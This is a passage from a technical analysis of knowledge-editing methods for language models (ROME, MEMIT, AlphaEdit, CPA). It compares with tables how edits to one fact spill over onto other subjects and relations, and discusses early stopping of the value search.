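In each row, the edit works for more names of its own subject but also damages more facts about other subjects. With ROME on Llama-2, locality drops by 1.5 points, which increases the number of lost answers by more than a third, from 3.9% to 5.4%. Yan and colleagues describe the drop in locality as below 1.6 points. That is roughly right for Llama-2, but the losses on Qwen2 reach 8.5 points with MEMIT and 16.1 with EMMET.

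Since d hardly changes, the extra damage must come mainly from the adapter altering keys that it should leave alone. The training loss may explain this. Yan and colleagues call their method contrastive, but the loss contains only keys of the edited subject and has no term that pushes other subjects away. The key for the Louvre is therefore protected only if the gate stays closed for it.

The experiment shows that changing the trigger can increase spillover even when the written change stays the same. It doesn't show how much of ROME's original 3.9% spillover a better trigger would remove.

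### A different value with the same key

*Causal Path Alignment* tests a change to the value on single edits. The method, CPA, replaces the usual search for v* with two steps. It first finds a hidden state at the last token of the relation, in a later layer, that makes the model give the new answer. It then searches for a v* at the end of the subject's name that reproduces this hidden state. The key and the update formula stay the same.

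*Causal Path Alignment* aims to stop an edit to one fact about a subject from changing others, so that editing the Eiffel Tower's location doesn't change its colour. It scores effects on the subject's other relations separately from effects on other subjects. The figures below come from 2,000 single edits per model, repeated five times.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Other subjects | Other relations |
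| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 99.8 | 75.4 | 45.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME with CPA | 98.7 | 76.5 | 72.2 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 100.0 | 79.3 | 52.8 |
| GPT-J | ROME with CPA | 99.6 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 99.8 | 82.2 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME with CPA | 96.2 | 84.0 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ROME | 100.0 | 61.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ROME with CPA | 99.5 | 83.4 | 84.5 |

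The score for other relations rises by more than 20 points on every model. The score for other subjects rises by only 1 to 3 points on three of the four, but a single ROME edit doesn't lower it much on those models. *Relation Also Knows*, which introduced this version of the benchmark, reports unedited scores of 78.6 for GPT-2 XL and 83.7 for GPT-J. If those scores apply here, CPA recovers about a third of the loss on GPT-2 XL and about 60% on GPT-J without changing the key.

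Qwen2.5 14B is the exception, with a gain of 22 points. ROME does unusually badly on this model, whereas MEMIT scores 79.8. *Causal Path Alignment* doesn't explain why. The result shows that a different value can prevent severe spillover, but the gain may depend on something peculiar to ROME's edits to this model.

It is not obvious why CPA should help other subjects. A question about the Louvre's location involves the same relation as the edit, so a value that acts through the relation does not specifically protect the answer about the Louvre. On GPT-J, moving the first step to a different layer changed the score for other relations but hardly affected the score for other subjects.

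A simpler possibility is that CPA's edits are weaker. If the full written change favours "Rome" by fewer logits, every neighbour is less likely to change to "Rome" as well. Efficacy does fall, by up to 3.6 points with ROME. The drop is much larger on zsRE with GPT-J, where efficacy fell from 99.9% with ROME to 87.1% with CPA, and generalization fell from 94.2% to 71.0%. *Causal Path Alignment* attributes this to zsRE's question format. Specificity was 26.9% for both methods, so the weaker edits did not protect unrelated facts any better there.

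Value-side gains probably don't come only from weaker edits, though. ROME-LTI, another method in the same comparison, uses extra samples to constrain the search. It raised the score for other subjects to 80.7 on GPT-J, 83.7 on Qwen2.5 7B and 70.5 on Qwen2.5 14B, while efficacy never fell by more than 0.3 points. Its gains were smaller than or about equal to CPA's.

### Both changes on single edits

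CPA also works with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The results for Qwen2.5 7B serve as a second ablation, though *Causal Path Alignment* doesn't present them as one, because AlphaEdit mainly changes the trigger and CPA changes the value. The table gives the score for other subjects under each of the four combinations, with efficacy in brackets.

| Trigger | Ordinary value | CPA value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MEMIT | 67.3 (100.0) | 82.7 (93.8) |
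| AlphaEdit | 83.6 (100.0) | 82.5 (92.0) |

AlphaEdit's trigger alone adds 16.3 points, and CPA's value alone adds 15.4. Using both is no better than using either one alone. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes can be made, as before, attributes about 8 points to the trigger and about 7 to the value.

This result is very different from the split on LLaMA-3 and close to the case where halving either p or d prevents spillover to the Louvre. AlphaEdit's trigger doesn't lower efficacy, whereas CPA lowers it by 6 to 8 points.

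The baselines use the settings from their own published code, so MEMIT and AlphaEdit may differ in more than the trigger. MEMIT's score of 67.3 is also oddly low, since ROME also uses C and scores 82.2 on the same model. Both changes could be compensating for a poor MEMIT setting. On GPT-2 XL, where MEMIT works normally, all four combinations score between 76.2 and 76.4, so there is almost no difference to attribute to either change.

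### Stopping the search early

The most direct way to test the length of d would be to run the ordinary search for v* but stop it sooner. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues proposed this kind of early stopping for lifelong sequential editing. For a single edit, the simplified model predicts both the benefit and the drawback of stopping early.

The table extends the running example with an earlier stopping point and a reworded question about the tower whose p is 0.8.

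| Search stops when "Rome" reaches | Effect g | Overlap above which the Louvre's answer flips | Lead of "Rome" on the reworded question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just over 50% | 4.0 | 0.75 | −0.8 |
| 90% | 6.2 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| 99.9% | 10.9 | 0.28 | 4.7 |

Stopping as soon as "Rome" overtakes "Paris" causes the least spillover to the Louvre, but the edit then fails on the reworded question. Stopping at 90% is enough for the edit to work on that question.

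Efficacy can't show where an edit stands on this scale, because an edit counts as successful whether "Rome" leads by 0.1 logits or by 10. To distinguish a better value from a weaker one, an experiment would have to compare the effects on neighbours between edits that give the edited answer the same lead. Neither SUIT's ablation nor the tests of CPA control for this lead.
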